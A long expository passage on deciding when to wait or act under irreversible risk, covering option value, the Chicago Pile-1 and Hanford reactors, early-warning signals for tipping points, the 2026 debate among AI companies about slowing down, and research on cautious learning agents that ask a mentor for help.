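But two checks that are each too weak to be useful alone may be useful together, and an agent that evaluated them one at a time would miss this. If each finds 40 percent of flaws independently of the other, the pair finds 64 percent. Even if the checks take two years and 1,000 people die in that time, there are still 4,000 people to save, and expected deaths from acting after two passes are about 2,900.

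The agent also has to know when to stop checking. After passing the 90 percent check, it could check for a second year, during which another 500 people would die. If the second check finds 90 percent of the remaining flaws, it reduces expected deaths by about 720, so it is worth the wait. A third check would reduce them by only about 70, so it is not. The flaws that survive one check are probably harder to find, though, and the second year is worthwhile only if it finds at least 63 percent of them.

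### When delay costs too much

Now suppose the chance of a runaway is only 1 in 10,000 if the safety argument is wrong. Acting now would cause about 810 expected deaths and save 5,000 people, so the agent can reasonably go ahead, though it might still do better by waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give a simple formula for this situation. If acting already looks better on average, the option value is the chance of bad news multiplied by the net loss that the agent avoids by heeding it. Here, the check has a 0.09 percent chance of finding a flaw. If it does, refusing avoids 800,000 expected deaths but gives up the 4,500 lives that acting would have saved:

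0.0009 × (800,000 − 4,500) ≈ 720 lives

So the agent should wait if fewer than about 720 people would die because of the delay, and act now if more would.

That advantage is small, so the agent should act now if there is more than about a 5 percent chance that it will be unable to act after the year is over. In the original version of the case, this risk is no reason to act now, because acting without a check was worse than never acting.

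Fisher and Hanemann were replying to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had argued that option value could be negative. They thought he had confused option value with the overall advantage of leaving land undeveloped. Option value is never negative, but the overall advantage can be if the early benefits of development are large enough. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point in 1974, writing that irreversibility alone is no reason to reject an action. Irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting now, but the agent still has to weigh the remaining benefit against what would be lost by waiting.

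Doing nothing can also be irreversible. A government that postpones pollution controls may lose an ecosystem that no later law can restore, whereas it can lift the controls if it later learns that people don't value the ecosystem much. In that case, acting early keeps more choices open. But the controls may require expensive equipment that has no other use, and lifting them won't recover that money. An agent should therefore ask what it could still do after each choice, rather than assume that waiting is more flexible.

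Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that uncertainty favours delay when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise in proportion to the size of the action. But if the agent can choose how much to do and the benefits are not proportional, the chance to learn doesn't always favour doing less at first.

### Knowledge that comes only from acting

All of this assumes that the agent can learn while it waits, but sometimes it can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company must drill to find out whether a rock formation holds enough oil to be worth extracting. They agree with Freeman that this strengthens the case for some drilling.

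They doubt it applies to most environmental decisions, though. Drilling reveals the benefits of drilling, but the uncertainty is usually about the harm, and researchers can often study that separately. For example, biologists can test whether the plants in a forest have medicinal uses without cutting the forest down. It also matters how much the agent has to develop to learn something. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. If so, the agent should develop very little at first and then decide about the rest.

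Learning by acting has a more serious drawback when a mistake could set off a runaway chain reaction, because the agent survives to use what it learns only if the action turns out to be safe, and by then it has already taken the risk. Acting in order to learn makes sense only if some version of the action is small enough for the agent to survive when it goes wrong.

An agent may also not realize that it has anything to learn. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state. In their example, a tribe never skips its dawn ritual, so it never finds out that the sun would rise anyway. The governor who offered the cobra bounty was just as wrong, but acting on his false belief happened to expose it.

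A little doubt would be enough to justify testing the tribe's belief. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 points and performing the ritual is worth minus 1. If the tribe skips the ritual for one day and its belief is true, it loses 9 points. If the belief is false, it saves 1 point that day and every day after. If the tribe thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the ritual is useless, it should run the test, as long as it would otherwise keep performing the ritual for more than about 900 days. If it were certain that the ritual worked, it would see no value in the test, however long it expected to continue.

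This calculation works only because a failed test would mean just one dark day. If the tribe believed that the sun would never rise again after a failed test, it would be right not to experiment and would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the sun still rising for a neighbouring tribe that sleeps late.

More evidence doesn't always help either. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between right and left. It believes that one succeeds 75 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, but it doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50 percent of the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, it sees a 50 percent success rate and concludes that left must be better. It switches to left, sees 50 percent again, and eventually switches back. This can go on forever, because no single result is impossible under the agent's beliefs, so it never has to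 abandon them.

An agent that uses option value to decide whether to wait can make a similar mistake. It calculates how much a check is worth from the flaws that it thinks possible. If it is sure that its model is complete, the calculation gives zero and the agent acts without checking. Halpern and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the agent allows for discoveries it can't describe. The value of an action *a* becomes

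s(a) × v + (1 − s(a)) × (the usual value)

where s(a) is the agent's guess at the chance that the action will produce something its models can't explain, and v is its guess at what such a surprise would be worth.

This gives the agent a reason to explore, but the formula uses the same v for every action, which is a poor fit when an action is irreversible. It is useful to be surprised while checking the safety argument, but a surprise after starting the chain reaction may be fatal. An agent in the worked case would need a separate v for each action, which would give it a reason to prefer checking even if it had no idea what the check might find.

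### What caution has cost in practice

After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and ran short of electricity. The government launched large campaigns to persuade people to use less. Because its targets differed between regions and changed over time, *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) could compare death rates under stricter and looser targets. It found that the campaigns significantly increased mortality, particularly on extremely hot days, and mainly because people used less air conditioning. Non-financial appeals explained most of the reduction in electricity use.

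So people died because of the precaution, though nobody could have identified most of them. They correspond to the 500 people who die during the check in the worked case. But some of the harm came from how Japan carried out the precaution. The study measures the effect of the energy-saving campaigns, and a government can close reactors without encouraging people to turn off their air conditioning in a heatwave. Whether closing the reactors was right also depends on the accidents it might have prevented.

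Critics of precaution often argue that governments waste money and lives on dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics or other writers had described in this way and checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed some regulation and later evidence showed with high confidence, meaning at least 67 percent, that the suspected risk wasn't real. Only four cases qualified:

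- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return, and it didn't.
- In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because officials believed that it caused cancer in people.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills dangerous microbes in food.

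In about a third of the 88 cases, the risk was real. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The rest included alarms that led to no regulation and cases in which critics had considered only one of several risks.

Four out of 88 is reassuring, but it isn't the rate at which precautions go wrong, because the list consists of cases that somebody had already complained about, and many are unresolved. Of the cases that Hansen and Tickner could settle as real or false, roughly one in eight was false. They also set aside cases in which a precaution against one risk created another, because they considered this a different problem from a false alarm. That definition is fair, but it excludes the deaths in Japan, and a precaution against a real danger can still do more harm than good.

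Critics sometimes blame caution for problems that have other causes. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975, utilities in the United States had already deferred 122 of 191 planned nuclear projects and cancelled nine, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Yet some critics argue that fear of accidents stopped the country from building nuclear plants after Three Mile Island in 1979 and left it dependent on fossil fuels.

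The swine flu case shows how hard it can be to keep a choice open. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Vaccine experts met in March to advise the government. One expert proposed manufacturing the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have started the slow work of manufacturing immediately and postponed the irreversible step of injecting 200 million people.

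The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others rejected the idea, reportedly during a break in the meeting, because they thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the large outbreaks began, and about 70,000 Americans died. But the minutes show no real discussion of the proposal. The government vaccinated 40 million people, and the programme caused some deaths. Nobody seems to have estimated how many lives a stockpile would have put at risk, so the experts couldn't compare that with the harm of vaccinating people unnecessarily.

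An alarm can be worth heeding even when most alarms are false. Suppose the one-year check in the worked case also reports a flaw in 10 percent of sound arguments. About 99 in 100 of the flaws it reports will then be false. The agent should still refuse to act, because with about a 1 in 100 chance of a real flaw, acting would lead to about 71,000 expected deaths and save 4,500 lives.

False alarms matter more if the action was already acceptable. In the milder version of the case, where a flaw has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a runaway, a 10 percent false alarm rate raises the expected deaths from waiting to about 1,040, compared with about 810 from acting now.

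### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that people should not try. Immune systems and predators recognise molecules partly by their shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape many of the defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and nobody could recall it once it had spread.

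The group included researchers who had worked towards mirror cells. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. In a 2025 reply in *Nature*, the biochemist Ting Zhu, who studies mirror-image molecules, agreed that mirror cells were a distant prospect but worried that broad restrictions would hold back useful work on the molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

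The theory of option value strongly favours waiting here. Delay sacrifices little while nobody can make a mirror bacterium anyway, and most of the expected medical benefits come from molecules that can't reproduce. Scientists can also learn about the danger without creating the organism, for example by studying how immune cells respond to isolated mirror molecules. Nobody has found mirror organisms in nature, so there is no natural record to rely on.

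It is harder to agree on where research should stop. Work on mirror molecules may lead to new medicines, but it may also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Each experiment may be harmless and easy to end, but scientists can't take back a method once they have published it. A ban could also last indefinitely without anyone finding out whether it was necessary, which is a reason to fund safety research during the ban.

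### Rivals who may act first

Waiting is less useful if somebody else may take the same action in the meantime. Suppose a rival of the agent in the worked case might act during the year without checking anything, and its action would be just as dangerous. The agent would still do better to wait unless the rival was more than about 93 percent likely to act. If the rival acts, the result is hardly worse than if the agent had acted, and if it doesn't, the check prevents most of the risk.

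The argument for going first also assumes that the rival is more dangerous than the agent and that acting first would stop the rival. If acting first would stop the rival, and the rival's action would be ten times as dangerous as the agent's, the agent should act now if the chance that the rival will act exceeds about 8.5 percent. But if going first wouldn't stop the rival, the agent only adds its own risk to the rival's, and waiting is better however likely the rival is to act.

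Two rivals can each make both assumptions about the other. Each then has a reason to act immediately, although both would prefer that everyone wait for the check. An agreement to wait can solve this if each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it.

The leading AI companies publicly debated this problem in 2026. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to slow down and promised to match that commitment.

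Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On this view, each company can decide for itself when to wait. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

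Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about which rivals matter. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on the petition "Pacing the Frontier" that American companies could coordinate, perhaps quite easily. He was much more worried about an arms race with China, in which both sides might take excessive risks. He compared this to the Manhattan Project testing its bomb despite a fear of igniting the atmosphere. The comparison is weak because the scientists had settled that question before the test, but his worry about China doesn't depend on it.

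Anthropic had already changed its own policy because of rivals. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles the calculation above, since a company with a year's lead can spend a year on checks before a rival catches up. But under such a policy, a company in a close race won't pause, even though that is when companies have the strongest incentive to skip checks. A joint slowdown would give even companies with no lead time for checks.

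The assumption that going first would stop a rival is doubtful for AI. A company that releases a powerful system doesn't prevent another from building its own, and may help it by showing what is possible. Racing might still make sense if the first company to build a sufficiently capable system could use it to defend against later ones, but nobody has built such a system, and the claim that it could do this needs as much checking as the claim that it is safe.

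Researchers also have to learn something during a slowdown. If they can study the relevant dangers in existing models, a year's pause could work like the one-year check. If the dangers appear only in more capable models, researchers will learn less during a pause on building those models. The pause's value will then depend on whether they use the time to develop better safeguards or ways to verify an agreement.

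## Approaching a dangerous threshold in small steps

When an agent can get the evidence it needs only by acting, it may be able to act on a small scale, measure the result and use it to decide how much further to go. Physicists at the University of Chicago did this in the autumn of 1942, when they built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a sports field.

### Building the first reactor

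The pile was a stack of graphite bricks, many of which held lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. Graphite slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape through the surface to keep a chain reaction going. Each new layer reduced the share that escaped, which raised k, the multiplication factor. The builders wanted k to pass 1 only once they were ready.

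The team could follow the rise in k because uranium gives off a few neutrons on its own. Each of these starts a chain of 1 / (1 − k) events on average, so the pile contains more neutrons as k approaches 1. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and the next morning they measured its activity.

To forecast when k would reach 1, Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's count (*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, 1952). This ratio would have stayed constant as the pile grew if the materials had been only just good enough to sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile. Instead it fell toward zero, which it would reach when k reached 1.

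| Layers | Foil count per minute | Radius squared / count | Forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Each forecast in the last column is based on a straight line through that row's ratio and the one above it. The early forecasts were too low, which is the safer mistake because anyone relying on them would have become careful too soon. Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56, and the team stopped at layer 57.

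The original plan, which called for a sphere of about 75 layers, was a much poorer guide. According to the official history in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Those estimates were cautious about whether the pile would work at all, so the design included plenty of material. They were dangerous for anyone trying not to cross the threshold by accident, because the pile became critical sooner than they predicted. Builders who trusted the plan and took no counts could have started a chain reaction while still stacking bricks.

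Well before the critical layer, the team put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. They took the strips out once a day to check their progress. Any one strip was enough to keep k below 1. If a detector registered too many neutrons, weights would also pull two safety rods into the pile. Argonne National Laboratory adds that Walter Zinn operated another emergency rod by hand, while Norman Hilberry stood ready with an axe to cut a rope.

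On 2 December the physicists slowly withdrew the last strip, and the reaction began to sustain itself. They let it reach about half a watt before the automatic safety rods dropped in and stopped it. With all the cadmium removed, k was about 1.0006. Ten days later they ran the pile at about 200 watts, but went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

### Why the physicists had time to react

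Fermi found that the reaction in a graphite pile took about a minute to double with k at 1.0006. Doubling at that k takes about 1,150 generations, and a neutron typically causes another fission within roughly a thousandth of a second, so one might expect the reaction to double every second or so.

The difference comes from delayed neutrons. Most neutrons emerge at the moment of fission, but about 0.65 percent come from fission fragments that decay seconds or even a minute later. As long as k is below about 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so it grows slowly enough for a person to push a rod back in. Above that level, it can grow without them, and with k at 1.01 it would double about five times a second.

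So the physicists crossed one threshold while staying well short of a far more dangerous one, and Fermi thought the pile was rather easy to control by hand. Other chain reactions may have nothing like delayed neutrons to slow them down. An agent should plan never to cross the threshold unless it has a reason to expect slow growth above it.

### Forecasting a threshold from the counts

An invented example with rounder numbers shows how the method works. Suppose a fixed source of neutrons gives 100 counts a minute on its own. Let M be the factor by which the pile multiplies that count. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a US Energy Department training handbook, gives the relation

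1 / M = 1 − k

and estimates the left-hand side by dividing the original count by the current one. The operator therefore doesn't need to know k in advance.

| Layers | Counts per minute | 1 / M | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 36 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 38 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The counts are hard to extrapolate because they rise without limit as the pile approaches the threshold. Their inverse falls by 0.025 per layer and reaches zero at layer 40.

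A simple rule is to go at most half the remaining distance at each step. From layer 32, with 8 layers to go, the operator may add 4. From layer 36 the limit is 2, and from layer 38 it is 1. The jump from layer 20 to 32 breaks the rule, and the operator should have stopped at layer 30 for another count. If the forecast is accurate, each full step doubles the count, so the rule adds little time. Going from 1 / M = 0.5 to below 0.05 takes four steps.

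The rule works if the forecast puts the threshold less than twice as far away as it really is, but sometimes the error is larger. Suppose 1 / M is 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.45 at layer 28. A straight line through those readings reaches zero at layer 52, so the rule allows 12 more layers. If 1 / M then starts to fall more steeply and the true threshold is at layer 40, that one step takes the pile to the threshold. A fixed limit of, say, four layers at a time would have given the operator two more readings before layer 40.

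The counts can also reveal a missing ingredient. In the worked case, the engineers calculated k as 0.97 but overlooked a pathway that raised it to 1.02. Suppose they could first run the process in small samples, from which most of the particles that carry the reaction escape, and that the overlooked pathway raises k by the same proportion in each sample. With a source of 100 counts a minute, they would see this:

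| Calculated k | Expected count | Actual count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 211 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 630 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,865 |

A 5 percent error in k is easy to miss in the smallest sample, but it nearly doubles the count in the largest. The engineers would therefore have clear evidence, while the reaction was still dying out, that their theory was wrong. They should then base the next step on the counts, which put the threshold at the point where they had calculated k to be about 0.95. If they kept using the theory and went half the distance to the threshold it predicted, the true k would be 0.999.

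### Hanford and the missing ingredient

The next big test of this approach came at Hanford, in Washington state, where the chemical company DuPont built reactors to make plutonium for bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how workers spent two weeks loading uranium into the first one, the B Reactor, and taking measurements. They started it up just after midnight on 27 September 1944. It ran without trouble for about three hours, at a higher power than any reactor before it. Then the power began to fall, and the reaction died out. Some hours later the reactor could run again, but then the reaction died out once more.

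The physicist John Wheeler worked out the cause from the timing. He later explained that the delays suggested one substance was decaying into another that absorbed neutrons. He found a match on a chart of atomic nuclei. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of about seven hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons far more strongly than any other substance known at the time. It decays with a half-life of about nine hours, which is why the reactor recovered when left alone.

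With 901 of its tubes loaded, the reactor could sustain only about 3 of the 250 megawatts it was designed to produce, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that ran the bomb project. In theory, 1,500 tubes were enough, but DuPont had built 2,004. The physicists predicted that the reactor would produce less than 100 megawatts with 1,600 tubes loaded and more than 200 with all of them. They expected further gains as impurities burned away, and the reactor reached its design power in early 1945.

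People who were involved disagree about who deserves credit for the extra 504 tubes. In a letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, George Bankoff credits a DuPont engineer named Worthington, who applied the one-third margin then normal in chemical plants. Weinberg (2004), who worked on the original design, replied that the lower number was due to a shortage of uranium. He had heard that Fermi first suggested the increase and that George Graves of DuPont made the decision. Dale Babcock, also of DuPont, recalls in an account published by the Nuclear Museum that he and Graves warned managers the smaller design would probably fall short of its power target.

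None of these explanations involves xenon. The Manhattan District notes that the designers expected some fission products to absorb neutrons but could not know how strongly. A general margin helped because it didn't depend on identifying the problem in advance. Atomic Archive reports that some scientists had objected to the extra tubes as excessive caution.

The extra fuel would have been dangerous without a second margin, in the number of control rods. After a shutdown, the xenon decays but the fuel that compensated for it remains, so k can rise much higher than the designers had planned for. The Manhattan District considered restarts much more hazardous than anyone had expected. Calculations had indicated that the reactor needed about three control rods, but the designers had given it nine, and the additional rods proved essential for holding it safely during a restart. An agent that adds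 a margin to make sure a process works should therefore check that it can still stop the process.

### When small steps protect

Small steps worked at Chicago because the danger grew smoothly, the counts rose before anyone was at risk, the builders could reverse each step, and the small pile followed the same physics as the finished one. If any of these conditions fails, small steps may make an agent more confident without making it safer.

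The danger may not grow smoothly. Interdependent networks can collapse all at once, so an engineer who removed links gradually and watched only the share of parts still working would see no reason to stop before the collapse. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes systems that tip because conditions pass a threshold from those that tip because conditions change too fast. In the second kind, ten small steps may be safe if taken slowly but not if taken quickly.

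*A step may be hard to reverse.* Operators at Hanford could stop the chain reaction within seconds, but that didn't undo the damage neutrons had already done to the graphite, which swelled and bowed the tubes that held the fuel. By 1946 this worried the operators so much that they put the B Reactor on standby, partly so that all three reactors wouldn't wear out at once. Other systems show what ecologists call hysteresis, where going back one step isn't enough. Suppose a lake turns murky when pollution reaches 10 units and clears only when it falls below 4. If someone raises pollution one unit at a time and goes back to 9 when the lake turns murky, it will stay murky.

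*A small trial may leave out something that matters at full scale.* The clearest example is xenon, which builds up in proportion to the rate of fission. The early piles produced too little of it to notice. Chicago Pile-1 ran at up to about 200 watts that December, and the B Reactor's design power was more than a million times higher. In the worked case, a pathway that operates only in a large volume would not affect small samples, so their counts would match the theory until the sample was too big.

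### Early-warning signals for tipping points

It is often hard to know whether a warning will come before the harm. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signals that would warn of many kinds of abrupt change, even when nobody understands the mechanism.

The main idea is critical slowing down, and Chicago Pile-1 illustrates it. The closer k was to 1, the longer the neutron count took to settle after a change. When one of the control strips was a centimetre from the critical position, this took about four hours. Many other systems also recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In a simple model, a fraction a of each disturbance remains one time step later, and random shocks of variance s² keep arriving. The variance of the system is then

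s² / (1 − a²)

The variance is 1.3 times s² when a is 0.5, 5.3 times s² when a is 0.9, and 10.3 times s² when a is 0.95. The correlation between successive measurements is a, so it rises too. Researchers therefore watch for rising variance and correlation, much as Fermi watched his counts.

The signals are less dependable than the counts, though. They appear when a system gradually loses its stability, but a large random shock can push it into a different state while its original state is still stable. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists other documented failures: shifts without any detectable warning, false alarms, and certain kinds of background noise that can imitate slowing down.

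Interactions between parts of a system can also make warning signals less reliable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses three simple systems with several variables and shows that the usual signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point, much later than a model with one variable would suggest. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) studies a system that can push another past its tipping point. In some cases there is a usable warning for the first system but none for the second. The paper also cautions that researchers can choose measurements and thresholds that fit past events very well and still get false alarms or missed warnings in future.

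In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested whether such warnings would be useful in practice for honeybee colonies. They began with models of a colony in which more and more foraging bees die. Above a critical death rate, the colony collapses, and in theory it should recover more slowly from disturbances as it approaches that rate. In simulations lasting 10,000 days, all the indicators of this slowing became statistically significant. But that is more than 27 years, and beekeepers need a warning from far shorter records.

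Proverbio and colleagues then looked at temperatures from real hives. They detected the expected trends, but these did not distinguish well between colonies that later collapsed and those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor, but still a weak one. Hive temperature is also an imperfect measure of a colony's strength. They conclude that a system can produce a genuine warning signal that isn't useful for prediction.

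When an agent is taking small steps, a warning is usually worth heeding, because the agent loses little by stopping to investigate if it can still go back. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence, and it justifies another step only if the agent has good reason to think this particular danger would have produced a warning by now.

### A procedure for taking small steps

Before the first step, the agent should check the four conditions and look for anything that might appear only at full scale. If even the smallest version of the action could cause a catastrophe, the agent has to rely on its safety argument instead. Otherwise, it can proceed as follows.

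1. **Step size.** Go at most half the distance to the nearest credible forecast of the threshold, and set a fixed maximum as well, in case the forecast is badly wrong. Change one thing at a time, so that the cause of any surprise is easier to find.
2. **Waiting time.** Take a reading only after the system has settled, which takes longer near the threshold. Allow for slow effects too. The B Reactor ran well for three hours, so hourly readings would have looked fine at first.
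3. **Stopping rule.** Write down the expected reading before each step, along with the difference that will halt the work. If the engineers in the worked case expect 1,000 counts, random variation should rarely take them more than about 100 away, so 1,865 is a clear reason to stop. A surprise in the safe direction should also halt the work, because it too means that the model is missing something. At Hanford, the physicists tested the xenon explanation with runs at low power before they loaded more fuel.
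4. **Margin.** Decide in advance where to stop for good, and leave more room than the largest plausible omission would use up. If a missed pathway could add 0.05 to k, an agent that stops at a calculated 0.97 has too little room, while one that stops at 0.90 still has some left. Someone without a stake in finishing should have to approve any later reduction in the margin.
5. **Shutdown.** Have a way to stop the process before starting it, and make sure that it works faster than the danger can grow. The American Nuclear Society's standard for critical experiments, quoted in a reply to an inquiry by ANS (2026), requires every safety device to be able to shut the experiment down and to lower k faster than any expected operation can raise it. At least two detectors must each be able to trigger a shutdown without help from the control system, and a safety device that loses power must trigger one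 too. The agent should also test the shutdown against the particular failure it fears, because a system built for a different one may not help, as in the Iberian blackout.

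## Building this caution into artificial agents

A person following this procedure can notice that something looks wrong even without a rule about it. An artificial agent often acts faster than anyone can check, so its designers have to build caution into how it learns and chooses. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, some with mathematical guarantees, but each depends on something a real agent may not have, such as a complete set of possible worlds or a supervisor who knows what is safe.

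### Why trial and error fails

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Theorists judge the agent by its regret, which is how much less it earned than it would have by following a good policy (a rule for choosing actions). The usual guarantee is that average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that algorithms with this guarantee essentially try every behaviour and keep what works. That is acceptable only if no mistake is permanent. Some of the theory assumes that actions never permanently change the environment, and some assumes that somebody resets the agent before each attempt.

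An agent could make only 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps, which is an excellent average, and still kill everyone with one of them. An agent that can learn only from its own actions cannot avoid this risk.

The agent therefore needs knowledge from elsewhere. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proposes leaving exploration to a mentor, who may be a person. The mentor doesn't have to be especially good at the task, but the designers must trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they fear, so for flying they would choose a pilot.

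### Pessimism about the world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with a cautious way of using causal models. Their agent starts with a set of possible world-models and a degree of belief in each, which it updates as it observes the results of actions. To choose an action, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, β. It then applies the maxmin rule to the selected models, picking the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

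Suppose an agent has three models of what will happen if it acts, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Belief in the model | Payoff from acting |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | +10 |
| 0.09 | +8 |
| 0.01 | −500 |

The average payoff is 9 + 0.72 − 5 = 4.72, so an agent that maximizes expected value acts. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the top two models, which together hold 0.99 of its belief. The worse of these gives +8, so it acts too. With β = 0.995, it has to keep all three models, the worst payoff is −500, and it does nothing. (Cohen and Hutter's rewards run from 0 to 1, but rescaling these payoffs to fit wouldn't change any of the choices.)

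The agent in the worked case assigns a probability of 0.999 to the safety argument being sound and 0.001 to its being flawed. If β is below 0.999, the agent ignores the possibility of a flaw and acts. If β is 0.999 or above, it judges the action by the flawed case, which implies 8 million expected deaths, and does not act.

To decide whether to ask the mentor or choose for itself, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result exceeds the agent's own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

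Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns a reward of one half. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

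Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, imagine a twin of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can tell the twin from the true model, so the agent's belief in the twin stays at a fixed fraction of its belief in the truth. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the twin, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

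(1 − β) / w

where w is its initial belief in the twin. If w is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 10 percent when β is 0.9999 and 1 percent when β is 0.99999.

The agent avoids a catastrophe simply because it is new, so nobody has to describe the catastrophe to the agent or even think of it. But the agent also avoids new events that are harmless or beneficial, so the mentor has to do everything new first. And once the mentor has caused a particular kind of event, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't cause it again.

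The theorem also assumes that the true world is in the agent's set of models. Cohen and Hutter can make that assumption almost trivial by including every world that a computer program could simulate. But no computer could update beliefs over such a set in practice, and w may be extremely small. To give the agent much stronger initial beliefs about the true world, they suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for a long period at the start. A smaller set of models would make the agent possible to build but might leave out the factor that matters.

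They also see a problem with relying on a supervisor who only watches and steps in when necessary. The supervisor may not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell do not use world-models. In each round, their agent observes a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of all the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. To survive 10,000 rounds with 99 percent probability, it can accept a risk of only about one in a million per round.

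They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a risk of up to 1 in 20,000, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that can ask the mentor only 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 80,000 at best, whereas the mentor would certainly survive.

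The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and similar situations call for similar actions. The second condition, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is

extra risk from copying the mentor's action in another situation ≤ L × (distance between the situations)

where L is a constant. Their algorithm gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following. Now and then it asks a question at random and lowers the weights of the policies that would have chosen differently. Otherwise it picks a policy at random according to the weights and checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks. Learning the policy makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps the remaining ones small.

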